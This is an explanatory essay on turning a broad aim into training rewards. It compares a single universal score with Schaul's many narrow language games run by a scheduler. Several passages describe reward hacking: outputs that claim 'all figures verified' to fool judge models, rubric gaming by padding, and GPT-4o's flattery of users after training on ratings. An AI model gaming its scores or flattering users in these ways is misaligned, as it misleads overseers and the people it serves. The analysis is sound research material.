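# Scoring a broad objective through many narrow games instead of one universal score

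## Why a broad aim is hard to turn into a score

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring what it does. The machine tries something, a rule turns the outcome into a number, and a training program adjusts the machine to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method has worked very well in chess and Go, where the rules determine who won. Developers now apply it to aims that have no such rules, such as making a system generally capable or useful to the people who work with it. A *broad objective* is an aim of this kind before anyone has turned it into a number. A *universal score* is a single rule meant to rate any behaviour in any situation by how well it serves that objective.

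It has proved difficult to write a universal score that stays accurate when a system is trained hard to maximize it. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, proposes training on many narrow games instead, each with its own score. Researchers disagree about whether this removes the difficulty or only shifts it elsewhere.

### What a score does in training

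Reinforcement learning usually comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to continue text from a very large collection of writing and to imitate a smaller set of good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. This cycle repeats many times. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* and the score its *reward*. Training aims to increase the average reward of the policy's responses across the training prompts.

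At this stage the score is the only information about which behaviour to repeat. If a firm cares about honesty but the score does not measure it, training treats an honest answer and a dishonest one with the same score alike. Many training runs add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model, usually measured by *KL divergence*, which is how far apart two probability distributions are. The penalty limits how far training can go, but it adds no information about what the firm wants. Training also cannot repair a bad score because, as Schaul notes, a system uses feedback to correct its behaviour but has no way to correct the feedback itself. Even a flawless score does not guarantee that training will find the best behaviour, since a policy earns reward only for responses it tries.

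Developers cannot measure a response's usefulness directly, so they score a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they want. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they build proxies from human annotations, labels from other AI systems, or programs that check answers. One common proxy is a *reward model*, a second neural network trained on pairs of responses to predict which one a person would prefer. Such a proxy can be quite accurate on the responses a model ordinarily writes, but training changes those responses, and the proxy may be less accurate on the new ones.

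### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. People now usually put the point more broadly: a measure stops being reliable once someone makes it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how this happens in training. Raising the proxy at first improves performance on the true aim, but past the point where the correlation between the two breaks down, further training makes true performance worse.

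*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a model that can give three outputs, A, B and C, to one prompt. The proxy is 60% true acceptability and 40% some irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. Output C has a lot of that feature, while A and B have little.

| Output | How often the model writes it before training | True acceptability | Proxy score |
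|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

This proxy looks good on ordinary outputs, since A beats B on both counts and C is rare. Average acceptability before any selection is about 0.74. If the developer draws four outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the average rises to about 0.84, because four draws usually include A and seldom include C. If the developer draws a hundred instead, the average falls to about 0.47, because most batches of that size include C, which always gets the highest proxy score.

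Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model's score, which they called the gold score, in place of human ratings. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on labels from the large one, then optimised a language model against the proxies. The gold score rose and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. When they picked the best of *n* responses, the gold score followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are constants fitted to the proxy. The gain therefore peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and disappears by *d* = α/β. Proxies trained on more data were less prone to this decline in gold score.

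Optimizing a proxy does not always make the gold score fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained with a KL penalty and saw the gold score level off, although 41% to 66% of the proxy's gain was not matched by a gain in the gold score. (Both experiments use a model's score as the truth, so neither measures quality directly.) Much depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a fairly mild example, drafting basketball players by height alone. Height and skill are imperfectly correlated, so the tallest candidates will be somewhat less skilled than their height suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the proxy as the goal plus an error and finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. But if very large errors are common enough that the error has a thicker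 tail than the goal, then among the highest proxy values, a higher proxy goes with a lower goal.

### A useful office assistant

Suppose a firm wants to train a language model to be a useful office assistant that handles correspondence, bookkeeping, travel, some programming and whatever else comes up. The firm has plenty of computing power and needs a measure to train the model against, preferably a single score. There are several obvious candidates.

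It could use customer ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from whoever received the reply. OpenAI added a reward signal of this kind to an update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, released on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Tests on a small group of users had looked good beforehand, though some expert testers had said that the behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its early assessment was that the ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Because ratings were only one of several changes, the case does not show what training on ratings alone would do, but it does show that they push a model towards flattery. The same problem could arise in the firm's office, where the employee who wrote a weak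 budget proposal rates the assistant's opinion of it.

Even hours saved, which looks like a more objective measure, depends on what is counted as a loss. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) measured the hours that Microsoft's office assistant saved. Staff logged how long each task took and estimated how long it would have taken without the tool. For data analysis, the average saving was 2 hours a task. It fell to 0.6 hours when the evaluators counted as a loss the time spent on outputs nobody used and on tasks staff took on only because they had the tool. For generating images, the same adjustment turned a saving of 1.5 hours into a loss of half an hour. In the survey, 72% of respondents said they were satisfied, but in observed sessions people with the assistant took 25 minutes over an Excel analysis, compared with about 20 for people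 without it, and scored lower on accuracy. Only a handful of people took part in those sessions.

The time savings may be real. A second British evaluation, at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026), surveyed a large comparison group of non-users and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day, though all its outcomes were again self-reported. But time saved is a poor measure of usefulness, even when it is counted correctly. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median estimates of the gain in value ran from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected a gap like this, because people spend some of the saved time on low-value work that the tool has made quicker. Neither department trained a model on these figures, but a firm that did would be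 rewarding its assistant for speeding up work that nobody needed.

The remaining option is a judge model, a second language model that reads each piece of work and marks it, often against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. Developers use such judges for open-ended tasks that have no single correctness signal, according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The judge's mark can depend on things other than the work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) used a keyword search to find training responses that included claims of their own correctness or compliance with the rubric. Their mean score was 0.83 in training but 0.42 when the language model Qwen3-32B regraded them. The regrader is also a model, and because the responses were selected by keyword, the gap can't be generalized to the average answer. Still, an assistant trained this way may learn to raise its score by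 adding "all figures verified" to a reconciliation it never checked.

### Four games cut from the same aim

The firm could instead choose specific tasks from the assistant's job and score those rather than its overall usefulness. A *narrow game* is a bounded task with fixed rules, an end, and a numerical score for each player. It doesn't need an opponent. The *scoring function* is the rule or program that computes the score from what happened in the game, and a *verifier* is a scoring function that checks an answer mechanically. Schaul defines "language games" in much the same way, but also requires that the players read and write language.

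| Narrow game | How it ends | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reconcile invoices | The assistant submits a list that pairs payments with invoices | Every pair, against a known answer |
| Book a trip within a budget | The assistant submits an itinerary | Dates, connections and total price |
| Repair a failing program test | The assistant submits changed code | Whether the test now passes |
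| Agree a delivery date with a supplier | Both sides accept a date, or talks break off | Whether the date meets the deadline |

A program can score the first three games from start to finish. For the invoices, the firm can generate practice ledgers whose correct matches it already knows. For the trip, the firm has to write the constraints into the rules. The score will cover only those constraints, so a 5 a.m. departure passes unless a rule excludes it.

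The supplier game is hard to check mechanically. A program can compare the agreed date with the deadline, but it cannot check whether the supplier would have accepted an earlier date, whether the assistant bluffed about a rival offer, or whether the supplier will want to deal with the firm again. The firm needs a person or a judge model to assess those things, and a judge model brings back, on a smaller scale, the problem of the unchecked claim "all figures verified". The supplier is also a player with its own score, so the same conduct by the assistant can score well against one supplier and badly against another.

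Using many games also requires a *scheduler* to determine which games the assistant plays, how often and in what order. The scheduler may be a person, a fixed timetable or a program. If it assigns nine rounds in ten to invoices because practice ledgers are easy to generate, the assistant may become excellent at bookkeeping but remain bad at negotiating.

*Coverage* is how much of the broad objective at least one game tests. It is incomplete here. The firm would want a useful assistant to keep a salary file from a curious colleague, choose which of two urgent requests to handle first, and tell a manager when a plan will not work, but none of the four games involves any of these.

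The firm may hope that the assistant picks up some of them anyway. *Transfer* is the change in performance on one game caused by training on another. Practice at repairing code might make the assistant more careful with ledgers. Transfer can also be negative, as when the same practice makes the assistant curt with suppliers. To measure transfer, the firm can keep a fifth game, such as auditing expense claims, out of training and test the assistant on it before and after.

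There are three positions on what the firm should do. The first is to keep looking for one universal score, on the view that a single number can in principle express everything the firm wants. The second, which follows Schaul, is to train on many narrow games under a scheduler, on the view that reliable scores are easier to design for small tasks. The third objects that whoever chooses and weights the games must already know how much each matters to the whole, which amounts to having the single objective again. The disagreement is about whether narrow scores are easier to get right, whether skill at many games adds up to the broad aim, whether a scheduler can work without a universal score, and what training does to whatever the games omit or misscore.

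## The case for one universal score

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*: people can treat anything they mean by a goal or purpose as maximizing the expected total of a single number received step by step. If he is right, a single score can capture what the firm wants from its office assistant, and the firm only has to find that score.

### What one number can express

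*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies which goals fit the hypothesis. It treats a goal as a ranking of *histories*, which are records of everything the system observed and did. Because outcomes are uncertain, the ranking also covers lotteries, such as an even chance of either of two histories. The paper proves that a step-by-step reward can reproduce a ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms, the first four of which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

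| Axiom | What it requires | An office goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | The firm cannot compare a frank assistant with a kind one, and does not think them equal either |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | The firm prefers fast to thorough, thorough to cheap, and cheap to fast |
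| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better | The firm sets a limit on the average number of payment errors |
| Continuity | If A beats B and B beats C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | No saving of time can make up for any risk of a leaked file |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step | Two newsletters must have different cover pictures, whichever picture comes first |

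When a ranking satisfies all five, the value *u* of a history follows the rule *u*(step, then the rest) = *r*(step) + γ(step) × *u*(the rest), where *r* is the reward for the step and γ sets how much later events count.

The independence axiom is the least obvious. Suppose the firm wants to save as many hours as possible while keeping expected payment errors to one a month or fewer. Assistant A saves 10 hours and makes one error, assistant B saves 30 hours and makes two, and assistant C does nothing. The firm prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose the firm must choose between two coin flips. A flip between A and C gives 5 hours and half an error on average, while a flip between B and C gives 15 hours and one error. Both are within the limit, so the firm prefers the flip between B and C. No single reward can reproduce both preferences. The firm could make its preferences consistent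 by subtracting a fixed number of hours for each error, but then enough saved hours would outweigh any number of errors.

The fifth axiom matters because the theorem concerns *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the latest step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that some tasks have no such reward and provided algorithms to detect them. Bowling and colleagues point out that with the first four axioms alone, a single number for the whole history still exists, though computing it may require remembering everything that happened. That is less of a problem for language models than for robots. Language model developers commonly treat an entire response as one action with one score, a setup described in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and scoring finished work this way does not require the fifth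 axiom.

This result gives substantial support to a single score. If a firm has consistent preferences and no absolute prohibitions or limits on averages, one number can express its goal. But the theorem assumes the firm already has a ranking of everything its assistant might do, and no firm does. Bowling and colleagues' efficient algorithm needs that ranking to produce a reward.

### Abilities from a single reward

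*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a claim about abilities instead of goals. It proposes that perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities associated with intelligence can all arise in a system that maximizes one reward, provided its environment is rich enough to require them. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to tell clean plates from dirty ones, handle them, remember where they go, and perhaps persuade children to make less mess, but nobody would need to write a separate score for any of these.

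Silver and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing. Earlier researchers had divided Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, pursued each with its own objective, and found it very hard to combine the results. AlphaZero received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. It discovered new openings and learned to balance influence against territory, and these abilities worked together without further engineering. The example counts against splitting a broad aim into parts, because someone must later recombine them. Go is an easy case, though, because its rules determine who won. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are far narrower than the natural world, and they offer no guarantee about how much experience a system would need.

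They also suggest that the choice of reward hardly matters. A system that earned one point for each round pebble might have to learn about tides, build tools, persuade people to help and eventually found a company that collects pebbles. If so, designers who only want general competence need not worry much about the score, but those who want a useful system must choose it carefully, because the pebble collector would be highly competent and do nothing for the firm. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, noted that the pebble story closely resembles a well-known thought experiment about the dangers of AI, in which a superintelligent system told to make paperclips consumes every available resource.

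### Several rewards kept apart

Vamplew and colleagues argue that intelligent systems have to balance conflicting objectives and should receive a separate reward for each. Part of their argument is that a weighted sum, which Silver and colleagues had mentioned as one way for a single reward to combine objectives, can miss a good compromise. Suppose a firm marks three assistants for speed and accuracy. The first gets 10 and 0, the second 0 and 10, and the third 4 and 4. The firm wants the third, but no weighting selects it. If the two weights add up to 1, the third assistant always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5.

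A different single number, such as the lower of each assistant's two marks, does select the third assistant. So the example is a problem for weighted sums but not for other single scores. Vamplew and colleagues also point to *lexicographic* goals, in which a second objective matters only when options tie on the first. "Never risk a leak, and after that save time" is such a goal, and it violates the continuity axiom. A single number cannot represent this goal exactly, although a developer can come close with a very large penalty for leaks.

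Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals have many drives that work on different timescales (pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for days), and no brain chemical plausibly carries one reward for everything. Yet evolution produced all these drives by selecting only for reproductive success. They concede that a system trained on one reward might likewise develop several internal ones, but they think it is easier to design the separate rewards directly than to wait for a system to develop them.

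Vamplew and colleagues' practical argument is harder to answer. A system that learns from separate rewards can prepare policies for many different trade-offs, so the firm can switch from speed to accuracy without retraining it. If the assistant makes a bad decision, an engineer can see which objective it sacrificed and what a different trade-off would have produced, both of which a single total hides. But the assistant still has to choose a trade-off whenever it acts, and Vamplew and colleagues describe that step as maximizing a utility that combines the objectives. Much of their disagreement with Silver and colleagues is about whether to combine the objectives before training, in the reward, or afterwards, when the firm chooses a policy.

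### A score over every computable environment

The most ambitious universal score comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They wanted to measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and took the range to be every environment that a computer program can describe. An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(*m*)) × V(π, *m*), summed over all environments *m*.

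- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *m* is an environment. It receives actions and returns observations and rewards, so its goal is built in. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right.
- V(π, *m*) is the total reward the agent can expect in *m*. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
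- K(*m*) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of *m*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The factor 2^(−K(*m*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of K(*m*). Legg and Hutter chose it to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which have most of the total weight.

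We can see the effect by comparing two agents across just three environments, whose shortest programs take 3, 5 and 10 bits. One agent is a generalist, and the other is a specialist that has mastered only the 10-bit environment.

| Length of shortest program | Weight | Generalist's expected reward | Specialist's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
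| 10 bits | 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The generalist's total is about 0.119 and the specialist's is about 0.017. Perfect play in the 10-bit environment adds less than a thousandth of a point. For the same reason, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low on the full measure, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

This universal score is a weighted sum over environments, each with its own reward, so it resembles a very large collection of narrow games. The dispute between the two approaches is partly about who sets the weights. Legg and Hutter use a formula that favours simple environments, which are not necessarily the useful ones. An office, with its tax rules, suppliers and their complaints, would take a very long program to describe, so success there would hardly count. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*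 (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for it.

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because nobody can calculate K in general. To know that a program is the shortest one for an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general procedure can identify which. Legg and Hutter accept this, since they meant to offer a definition and leave practical tests for later. They compare their definition with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern, which is useful even though people can check for only some patterns.

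The choice of programming language causes a more serious problem, because the length of a program depends on the language. *Universal Intelligence* treats this as minor because a program written for one language will run in another if a translator is added in front of it. K can therefore rise by no more than the translator's length, which should be small for reasonable languages. But K is an exponent in the weights, so a difference of seven bits changes a weight by a factor of 128. Suppose that in a second language the 3-bit environment takes 10 bits and the 10-bit environment takes 3. The specialist now scores 0.128 and the generalist 0.032.

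*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the score can depend on the choice of language. For any policy that a computer can carry out, however poor, Leike and Hutter construct a language that gives great weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the measure, will follow the policy if it is built on this language, unless the reward it can expect from doing so is already close to zero. Changing the language can therefore bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and the score of any policy a computer can carry out arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter call the measure, which Hutter helped to devise, "entirely subjective". The languages in their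 proofs are contrived, but in 2015 they saw no prospect of an agreed way to pick a natural one.

### An approximation that runs

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a test that a computer can run. They avoid calculating K by generating programs at random, bit by bit. Each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so short programs turn up more often and the weighting takes care of itself. Every sampled program then serves as an environment, and an agent's score is its average reward across the sample. (Tom Schaul had a related proposal in the same period that used games.)

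They chose the programming language BF, which has just eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces random values. They allowed each program 1,000 steps of computation per turn and discarded those that ran over. The first bit of every program determines whether to reverse the sign of its rewards, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

Legg and Veness tested a random agent, four simple learning algorithms and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. They used 10,000 sampled programs for every agent except MC-AIXI, which needs much more computing time. Over episodes of 100,000 turns, the agents finished in the order they expected, with the random agent last and MC-AIXI first. MC-AIXI learns slowly and lost its advantage in shorter episodes, so the ranking depended on the length of the test as well as on the weights. Small changes to BF made no qualitative difference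 to the results.

These results are encouraging but limited. The test ranked the agents as the experimenters expected, but these were a few simple agents whose order was hardly in doubt. Legg and Veness tried only one language, and they present their result as one data point. The environments were also nothing like ordinary work. Programs of fewer than five symbols produced dull environments, and the experimenters found many of the environments from programs of about 30 symbols incomprehensible.

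Legg and Veness acknowledge that the choice of language affects how much each environment counts toward the score. A language like Lisp, which handles lists compactly, would give more weight to environments built from lists. They suggest that an elaborate language modelled on the real world could weight each challenge by how often it occurs there. That would suit the firm much better than BF. But someone would have to build the language first, and in doing so would decide how much each part of the world matters.

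### General scorers for language models

In practice, developers who want one score for everything a language model writes use a reward model or a judge model, with or without a rubric. Either can score a letter, a spreadsheet formula or a travel plan, but the score may be wrong. Researchers have begun to measure how accurate these scores are.

The usual test of a reward model is whether it prefers the response already known to be the best of several. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes one such benchmark, RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 cases covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas, most with one good response and three bad ones. Results vary a great deal with the test. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) reports that one model, Skywork-Reward-8B, scored between 61.7% and 93.9% for accuracy on five general benchmarks, with an average of 76.5%. A firm that saw only the highest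 score would badly overestimate the model's reliability elsewhere.

High accuracy does not guarantee good training either. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes accuracy as necessary but not sufficient. It found the benchmark a good guide when a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of several responses, but a less reliable one when a training algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) updates the policy, because the outcome then depends on the training setup. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how three benchmarks of individual users' preferences rank reward models with how well policies performed after PPO training. The agreement was between 0.03 and 0.37, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The comparison was probably small, because all the reported values are odd multiples of 1/35, the only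 values that two rankings of six models without ties can give. Even so, it gives little reason to choose a reward model by its benchmark rank alone.

Judge models have their own errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* treats a judge's mark as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise raises marks about as often as it lowers them, so it tends to average out over many responses, but bias remains. If a judge consistently favours long or flattering answers, a policy can raise its average mark by writing more of them.

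Rubrics are meant to constrain how the judge scores a response. In the usual form, described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. For a letter to a late-paying customer, the firm might give a weight of 5 to stating the right amount, 3 to citing the invoice and 2 to a polite close. A letter that met every criterion except citing the invoice would score 7/10. To detect reward hacking, *Rubric Dropout* has a stronger judge from a different model family regrade the responses, and counts the criteria that only the training judge accepts.

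A strong verifier is not enough if the rubric is lopsided. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) includes results from Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who compared a model's answers before and after it was trained with rubrics and a strong verifier. The verifier preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. These judges rated the trained model's answers as more complete (up 1.07 points), but much less concise (down 2.91), less factually correct (down 0.85) and worse overall (down 1.02).

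The rubric was fairly clearly the cause. About 90% of its weight went to criteria that check whether a response includes something, such as a particular medical fact. A longer answer satisfies more of these, and few criteria penalized padding or mistakes. A stock sentence can just as easily satisfy a criterion that requires advice to see a doctor. The rubric-free judges were also language models, so their preference does not prove quality. But the pattern resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models in 2022. Better judging against the same rubric would not have prevented it.

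Developers are working on remedies. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* omits a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy has no fixed list to exploit. Rubrics have also become more specific. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* traces their use from Constitutional AI, which guided training with one fixed set of principles for every task, to recent work that uses a separate rubric for each prompt. The grader is still general, but its instructions are now nearly as narrow as the rules of a game.

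### Trade-offs and gaps

Despite these faults, a universal score can settle trade-offs between tasks, which a collection of separate games cannot. Suppose a new version of the office assistant is better at matching invoices but worse at negotiating with suppliers. Separate game scores record both changes but don't tell the firm whether the new version is better overall. A single score ranks the two versions, and if it comes from a weighted rubric, anyone in the firm can read the weights and object to them. Trade-offs also arise within a single afternoon. If a supplier calls while the monthly accounts are due, each game gives credit for only one of the two tasks, but a score for the whole afternoon can give credit for both and rank the possible ways of dividing the time.

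A universal score also leaves no gaps between tasks, because it has to rate any behaviour in any situation. None of the firm's four games involves a colleague who asks to see the salary file. A general reward model will grade the assistant's reply to that colleague even if nobody at the firm thought of the case. The grade may be wrong, and hard training will tend to exploit such errors. The four games alone provide no grade for that reply, so whether the assistant hands over the file depends on its earlier training and on whatever it happens to learn from the games about invoices, trips, code and delivery dates.

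## The case for many narrow games and a scheduler

Schaul accepts that a universal score may be possible in principle, as Silver and colleagues argue, but thinks it is harder to get right than the scores of narrow games. His position paper makes the case by argument and reports no experiments.

### A judge outside the system

The argument begins with a *closed system*, which takes in nothing from outside once it is running. An agent learns inside the system, and an *observer* outside it assesses how well the agent is doing. Because nothing enters the system, the observer's verdict never reaches the agent, which has to learn from a proxy inside the system, such as a reward function or a critic. The firm would have a closed system if it left its assistant for six months in a simulated office with invented ledgers, suppliers and colleagues, and no input from real staff. The managers who try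 out the assistant at the end would be the observers.

Few developers isolate training this completely. Schaul chose the extreme case because he is interested in systems that mostly improve themselves, and because people can supply only a limited number of labels and ratings. A milder version of the problem arises whenever a score replaces a person's judgement during training.

Schaul argues that an agent in a closed system improves only under three conditions. Its feedback must match what the observer wants, and keep matching it as the agent changes. Its experience must cover everything the observer cares about, which is difficult because the agent generates that experience itself and may drift into a narrow range. It also needs enough computing power, which Schaul sets aside on the assumption that computers will keep improving. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, calls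 these conditions an "implicit design checklist". It links failures of feedback to loops in which models confirm their own errors, and failures of coverage to a loss of variety in what models produce. This supports Schaul's account of what can go wrong, but not necessarily his proposal to use many narrow games.

His main illustration is a hypothetical system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture related to prime numbers. The observer only wants to know whether the system has found a proof, which would be a poor training signal because the answer is "no" until the end. Inside the system, the agent instead earns one point for each new proof of a statement from a given collection, with a program such as Lean checking the proofs. The agent can also invent intermediate results and store them for later use. It might eventually build up enough mathematics to prove the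 hypothesis. It might also spend years collecting points for theorems that don't help prove it, but every point would at least represent a correct proof. Schaul notes that the example avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, because proofs can be verified.

### From one score to many games

Most office work has no such verifier. Schaul considers the signals that developers already use to train language models and finds none sufficient for a closed system. Predicting the next word keeps a model close to real text, but a likely continuation is not always a useful answer. This signal also cannot guide a model beyond the text it learned from. Human ratings reflect what people want, but they come from outside the system. Reward models and AI judges can work inside the system, but the agent can exploit their errors.

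That leaves scores grounded in fact, such as whether payments match invoices. In language, these exist mostly for narrow tasks. With a single score, the firm therefore has to give up either trustworthiness or broad coverage. Schaul proposes keeping each score narrow and getting breadth by using many games.

He defines a *language game* as an interaction protocol plus a score for each player. The protocol is a set of rules, expressible in code, for how the players exchange language. In the firm's supplier game, the protocol would specify who writes first, how many messages each side may send and what counts as an agreement. Debates, negotiations and role-play can all take this form.

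The definition of a language game excludes almost nothing. Schaul says that, "almost tautologically", any interactive way of generating data with usable feedback is a language game. A chat in which a judge model marks every reply would qualify, so a universal score could be the scoring function of one very large game. The substance of the proposal is that there should be many games, each of them narrow.

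Schaul takes the term "language-game" from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who used it in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) for language together with the activities it is part of. Wittgenstein held that words get their meaning from use, and that there are countless kinds of use, with new ones appearing and old ones dying out. Schaul keeps the emphasis on interaction and the refusal to look for a single essence of language, and adds numerical scores. He asks readers to imagine philosophers deliberating for thousands of years, and doubts that any one game could occupy them that long without narrowing what they produce.

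Wittgenstein also used the word "game" to show that the cases of a concept need not all share a feature. Chess, patience and catch resemble one another, but it is hard to name anything that all games have in common. "Useful" may be a similar concept, which would explain why the firm struggles to write one rule for it. This does not rule out a universal score, because a neural network can learn to recognise a category that nobody can define.

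### How the scheduler replaces the universal score

Schaul calls the process of scheduling games the *meta-game*. It relies on a *meta-critic*, which judges whether each game as a whole is worth playing and does not mark individual answers. If the assistant plays four games for 10,000 rounds each, the meta-critic has to assess four games correctly, whereas a universal score would have to be accurate for 40,000 results.

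The games also don't have to be perfect for the meta-critic to use them. A game is worth keeping if playing it and learning from it makes a net-positive contribution. Schaul adds that the designers don't have to predict a game's value, because they can let the agent play it for a while and then look at the results.

Schaul says little about how a meta-critic would work in practice, but he suggests one way to build it, which is to steer the choice of games with a *validation set*, if one is available. This is a sample of tasks that represents what the observer cares about and that the agent does not train on. Suppose the firm writes 50 varied office tasks before training begins, with an answer key for each. The assistant passes 30 of them at the start. The firm then trains four separate copies, each on one game for a week, and tests them on the 50 tasks.

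| Game | Score in the game, before and after | Validation tasks passed, from 30 at the start | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconcile invoices | 60% → 95% | 37 | Keep |
| Book a trip within a budget | 70% → 96% | 34 | Keep, despite some 5 a.m. departures |
| Agree a delivery date with a supplier | 50% → 90% | 30 | Play less often |
| Answer complaints, marked by a judge model | 55% → 97% | 22 | Drop |

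The complaints game produced the largest rise in its own score and did the most damage elsewhere. Perhaps the judge scored long apologies highly, so the assistant began to apologise in every letter. The firm only had to notice the damage and drop the game, without having to foresee the problem or repair the judge. It kept the travel game because the benefits outweighed the early flights.

In this arrangement the assistant receives no reward from the meta-critic, so training does not push it directly towards the meta-critic's errors. Some indirect pressure remains, because a scheduler that keeps selecting games by the same 50 tasks will gradually fit the mix to those tasks. With only 50 tasks, the difference between 30 and 34 could also easily be chance. In addition, a game that helps on its own might do harm when combined with others.

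Schaul thinks it may be much easier to detect bad behaviour after it appears than to design games that prevent it. This is plausible for an obvious fault such as constant apology, but less convincing for behaviour that users enjoy. OpenAI's tests of its flattering GPT-4o update looked good before release, so a firm with similar tests would have kept whatever game taught the flattery.

Schaul then relaxes the assumption of a closed system. He expects builders of very capable systems to want to monitor training continually and intervene in it. Separate games would give designers control that a reward model with one number for everything does not, because they could read a description of each game, follow the agent's progress in it and change how often the agent plays it. If the invoice score has been flat for a month, for example, the firm can move those rounds to negotiation.

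### What Schaul concedes

Schaul argues that language games only reduce how precise feedback must be, and he does not claim that they guarantee alignment. He takes Athens's execution of Socrates for corrupting the young as a hint that a long process of learning through dialogue can depart from what outside observers intended.

A more ambitious scheduler could be an agent that decides when to switch games and which to play next. Because a game is a piece of code, a language model could also write new ones, starting with small variations on existing games. Schaul's second concession is that an agent that did both would run the whole meta-game, which "lacks the well-defined feedback mechanism of the inner language games". He leaves open whether an established measure such as learning progress, the speed at which a score is rising, would keep such an agent aligned and its experience broad. An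 assistant that followed learning progress alone might favor a faulty game because its score is easy to raise.

The firm can avoid this problem by scheduling the games itself, but then the system is no longer closed. A fixed validation set would keep it closed, as long as the set remains a good sample of what the managers want.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes a more general form of the difficulty. A model can improve on material it generated itself if something independent determines what counts as success, such as a proof checker or a trusted test of how fast a program runs. Improvement is harder when the aim is broad, because the evaluator may also have to improve. The meta-critic could easily have this problem, since fifty tasks written for a weak assistant may be a poor test of a much stronger one.

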